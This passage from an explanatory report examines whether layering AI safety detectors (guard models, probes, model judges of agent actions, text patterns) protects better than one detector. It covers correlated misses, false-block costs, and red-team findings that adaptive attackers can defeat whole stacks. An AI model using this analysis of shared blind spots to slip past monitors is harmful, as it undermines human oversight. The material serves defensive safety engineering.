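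| A researcher quotes it from a survey | Flag | Allow |
| The sentence alone | Flag | Cannot tell |

Version 2 is clearly better for the employee and the researcher, and the operator could adopt it in an afternoon. IBM's objection still applies to the last row, where no policy can supply the missing context. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the sentence is negative, since having different values isn't necessarily bad. The policy helps them find the word they disagree about, but they still have to agree on what it means.

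A written policy is therefore an improvement, but it has two practical limits. First, judges may ignore the new definition, as Alloula and colleagues found, so the operator has to check that it changes the results. Second, a correction takes effect quickly only at some stages. A guardrail can use version 2 of the policy the same day, and a nightly check can rescore old logs, but a model trained on data filtered under version 1 keeps the effects until the developer retrains it.

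### What to measure again after a move

A team that moves a detector to a new stage should first collect a random sample of the text the detector will process there and have people label it under that stage's policy. If harmful text is rare, the team also needs extra harmful examples to measure recall. It should then check the following.

- **Costs and base rate.** The team needs a new threshold even if the detector is exactly as accurate as before.
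- **Calibration.** The team should fit the temperature or the conformal cutoff again, and count how often the detector abstains.
- **Errors by group.** Recall and the false positive rate need separate figures for each language, common dialect, length and style of text.
- **The unit of text.** DeepMind's averaging probe worked on short prompts and failed on long ones. ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers when it checked them sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5.
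- **The influence of the prompt.** When Lek and colleagues tested whether the prompt distorts verdicts on answers, WildGuard and several other guards changed about 30% of their decisions. Guards with separate templates for prompts and answers mostly avoided this.
- **The definition.** Reviewers should read a sample of the disputed cases and decide whether the policy still makes sense for the new use.

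The sample size needed depends on the false positive rate the new stage can tolerate. If a data filter wrongly drops about 5% of harmless documents, 400 harmless examples are enough to measure that rate to within about 2 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail's false positive rate is below 0.05%, the team would need about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no false flags.

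## Do several layers protect better than the best single one?

A developer could put a detector at every stage of a model's life or spend the same money on one very good detector. The argument for several layers has three steps:

1. Every detector misses some harmful text.
2. Different detectors miss different texts.
3. Very little harmful text therefore gets past all of them.

Safety engineers call using several layers of protection defence in depth. They often draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but few of the holes line up. Hardly anyone disputes that every layer misses some problems, but the claim that different layers rarely miss the same ones is empirical, and the value of extra layers depends on how far it is true.

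### How misses combine

Suppose two detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful texts, and the service blocks a text if either one flags it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

joint misses = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. If each detector misses 10%, the result is

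- 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% if the misses are independent (ρ = 0);
- 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if ρ = 0.5;
- 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 = 10% if both detectors miss exactly the same texts (ρ = 1).

A miss rate of 10% is realistic for a good guard model. In the *TRACE* (2026) benchmark of 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances between the two types of error, missing 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 9.11% of harmless ones.

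At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector still catches nearly half of what the first misses. But a developer who assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%, and would underestimate the remaining harm by a factor of 5.5.

### How false blocks combine

If any layer can refuse a request, the share of harmless requests that the service blocks is

false blocks = f₁ + f₂ − share that both detectors flag.

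If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1.99% of them when their mistakes are independent and about 1.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Shared mistakes reduce false blocks but increase misses. With five independent layers at 0.05% each, the example service would refuse about 25,000 harmless requests a day, compared with 5,000 for one layer.

Lowering a single detector's threshold also catches more harm and causes more false blocks, so a fair comparison has to hold the false blocks equal. Suppose one detector misses 10% of harmful texts when it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and 6% when it wrongly blocks 2%. Adding a similar second detector, with both at the 1% setting, also brings false blocks to about 2%. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the pair misses only 1% of harmful texts, compared with 6% for the single detector. If the misses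 have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, which is only slightly better than lowering the first detector's threshold.

The operator could instead block a text only when both detectors flag it. This makes false blocks rare, but the pair misses 14.5% of harmful texts if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 19% if the misses are independent. Averaging the two scores, as Anthropic's production system does, is a compromise between these rules.

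### Do detectors miss the same things?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The test had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns. The others were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, each prompted to act as a judge.

| Pair | Missed separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
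|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

By the formula for joint misses, the two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the example.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of a typical single layer's miss rate. For the two judges this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. Using judges from different companies helped little. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers.

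The near-independence of patterns and judges may not hold everywhere. On another team's collection of risky code, where every check missed most cases, pairs of patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included attacks adapted to the checks.

Using a panel of model judges may also help less as language models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the judges would be less likely to catch each other's mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind that developers use as judges.

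Combining detectors that work in different ways seems to help even when they learn from similar data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic compared pairs of detectors on the same roughly 7,000 attack exchanges it had used to test its probes. Scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two classifiers did together.

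This comparison is fair on false blocks because Anthropic set every pair to the same refusal rate as the single detectors. Anthropic chose each pair's weights using the test data, which favours the pairs, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe-classifier pair.

The evidence from human attackers is weaker. Testers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 queries to the production system, which combines a probe with a classifier. They found five in 569,000 queries to the earlier cascade of two classifiers. At that rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

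### What happened when researchers combined defences

O'Brien and colleagues combined their training-data filter with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. They then tested whether the model could still answer questions about the unwanted biology.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt includes a document with the answer | Model answers well | Model does poorly | Model does poorly |
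| Someone fine-tunes the model on the unwanted papers | Protection lasts much longer | Protection fails early | About as good as filtering, perhaps slightly better |
| Fine-tuning and a supplied document together | Protection fails | Protection fails | Protection fails |

The two defences complemented each other in the first two tests. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when the prompt contained example questions and answers. But the last test combined fine-tuning, which weakens the circuit breaking, with a document that supplied the knowledge the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document may not gain much from the model anyway.

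They also tried a third layer, mixing documents with deliberately false biology into the training data. It gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the unwanted topics. The team suspects that the biology-like text helped the models guess test answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, against prompts that a program tailored to each defence. They also tested harmless prompts that were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

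| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The six others together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

In this test, the full stack was hardly better at stopping attacks than its best member. The difference between 3% and 2% is only two attacks out of 300, while the stack refused more than three times as many harmless prompts. None of the four pairs of weaker safeguards tested stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

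Together, the six weaker safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Judging by separate measurements of each safeguard, only 47% should have got through, and the full stack should have refused 60% of harmless prompts rather than 83%. Of the 100 harmless prompts, the stack refused 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the text that the model receives, so they can affect the others. Detectors that only read text shouldn't cause this problem.

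The best argument for layers in this experiment is that the guard model was less reliable against a second kind of attack, letting through 19%. A developer who has to choose one detector in advance can't be sure which will work best against the attacks that come.

### Why errors overlap, and what reuse saves

Detectors at different stages can share the same weaknesses for several reasons.

- **Training data.** A gap in a dataset affects every detector that learns from it. In one experiment, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The guard's false positive rate halved, but its recall fell by 17 points, because it had apparently begun to treat whole topics as safe.
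- **Policy.** If the written policy omits a harm, accurate detectors will all ignore it. Policy also affects the measurement of overlap. When the HaloGuard developers reviewed 3,107 errors, some turned out to be wrong benchmark labels or disagreements about policy. Two guards with the same policy would tend to share these apparent errors.
- **Base model.** Detectors that developers fine-tune from one language model may all inherit its poor grasp of a dialect or a technical subject.
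- **Difficult texts.** Some texts are hard for any detector. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap to difficulty, depending on how the calculation measures it. Choosing more varied judges may not remove this part.

Reusing one detector at every stage combines the first three causes, so a kind of harm the detector misses can get through every stage.

The data filter and the guardrail overlap less, because they check different texts. A detector may miss a dangerous fact in a dense scientific paper but catch it when the model explains it in plain language. Using one detector for both the reward and the guardrail is riskier.

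Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers to a set of prompts, and detector A flags 90 of them. The developer then trains the model with A's score as the reward, which eliminates 80 of those 90 answers but none of the other ten, so 20 harmful answers remain.

- If A is also the guardrail, it catches ten and misses ten. Its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%.
- If the guardrail is detector B, which also misses 10% but independently of A, it catches 18 and misses two.

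Reuse leaves five times as much harm in this example. Over-optimisation would widen the gap if the model learned to write more of the answers that A misses. Training might also generalise and remove some of those answers, which would narrow the gap.

Reusing one detector still saves a lot of labelling. If a detector needs 13,000 labelled answers, about as many as ShieldLM used, and three people each spend a minute on every answer, the labelling takes 650 hours of work. Five separate datasets would take 3,250 hours. Each placement needs its own test sample either way, but that is much smaller than a training set.

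A developer with two detectors could use one to filter the training data and supply the reward, and the other to guard live answers. Testing the complete system would still require a third detector or human labels. Yang's results suggest that the second detector should work differently from the first, which may matter more than whether it comes from a different company.

### Can layers stop a determined attacker?

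Bengio and colleagues support layering because every current safeguard has flaws, and they think a combination can offer much stronger protection. They also report that attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection still succeed about half the time, and that it remains uncertain how well today's safeguards work overall.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, also favours using several layers. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards vary widely between developers. It recommends screening the input, the model's reasoning and the output, so that one layer can cover gaps in another. It compares this to an aeroplane that can land safely after one engine fails.

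Critics reply that attackers who adapt to each layer can defeat the whole stack, a finding that Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge.

The aeroplane comparison works best for accidental failures. Engines usually fail separately, although a cloud of volcanic ash can stop all of them at once. An attacker looks for a weakness that all the layers share, so the layers' failures may be much more correlated under attack than they are on ordinary harmful texts.

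But the critics' finding doesn't show that extra layers are useless. If an attacker tries prompts at random and each has the same chance of getting through, the average number of attempts is one divided by the joint miss rate:

- one detector that misses 10%: 10 attempts;
- two detectors with a correlation of 0.5: about 18 attempts;
- two independent detectors: 100 attempts.

An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts than one who doesn't. Even so, more attempts produce more flags in the logs, so layers are most useful when somebody acts on those flags. They are much less useful against a harm that needs only one successful answer, or when the attacker can download the model and test it in private.

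### Dividing a fixed budget between layers

An extra layer is useful only for the harm that the existing ones miss. Its value for money is roughly

(extra harm caught × cost of a miss − extra false blocks × cost of a false block) / cost of the layer.

Suppose the example service's current detectors miss ten of the 100 harmful exchanges each day, and the operator considers one miss as bad as 100 false blocks. A second guard model would catch five of the ten but block 2,000 more harmless requests. Its net benefit is 5 × 100 − 2,000 = −1,500, so it would make the service worse even if it were free. A probe that catches three of the ten and blocks 50 more harmless requests has a net benefit of 3 × 100 − 50 = 250, so it is the better choice.

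Yang's test measured the extra harm caught by combining checks. The checks could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review, so the number of misses depends on whether someone is available to review. The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions got past each combination.

| Checks | Missed, if people review | Missed, if nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59 | 61 |
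| Opus and Haiku | 29 | 35 |
| Opus, Haiku and Sonnet | 26 | 32 |
| Opus, Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Opus and the patterns | 7 | 7 |
| Opus, Haiku, Sonnet and the patterns | 4 | 4 |
| All four judges and the patterns | 2 | 2 |

Without human review, one judge combined with the text patterns misses 7 harmful actions, while four judges miss 19. The single judge with patterns also costs about a quarter as much to run, because matching text patterns takes almost no computation. With human review, the four judges do slightly better, mostly because GPT-5.5 often refers actions to reviewers, but the operator then has to pay the reviewers as well.

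How much a layer adds also depends on which layers are already in place. With no reviewers, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges catches 13 more harmful actions, but only two more if the patterns are already in use. An operator should therefore recalculate the value of every remaining option after adding a layer.

A detector's accuracy by itself is a poor guide to how much it will add to other detectors. Yang improved the patterns with extra rules for cloud systems, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, but caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

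Besides being independent, a layer needs to cover the kinds of actions the agents take. The main set of patterns missed 46 of 87 harmful actions in a collection about subjects it wasn't written to cover, such as cloud systems. An operator whose agents mostly manage cloud systems would gain less from it than the table shows.

These calculations compare layers against one threat, but a model usually faces several. The developer of an open-weight model has more reason to spend on filtering the training data, because users can run the model without guardrails. A company that hosts its own model can get more from guardrails and log checks. Before adding a second detector for the same threat, it should look for threats that no detector covers, such as abuse spread over many exchanges that each look harmless.

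Some of the budget should also go to attacking the complete system, because adding up separate measurements made Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack look both safer and less restrictive than it was. The harmful texts that get past every layer in such a test are also the best sample for choosing the next layer, because the operator can run each candidate on them and count how many it catches.
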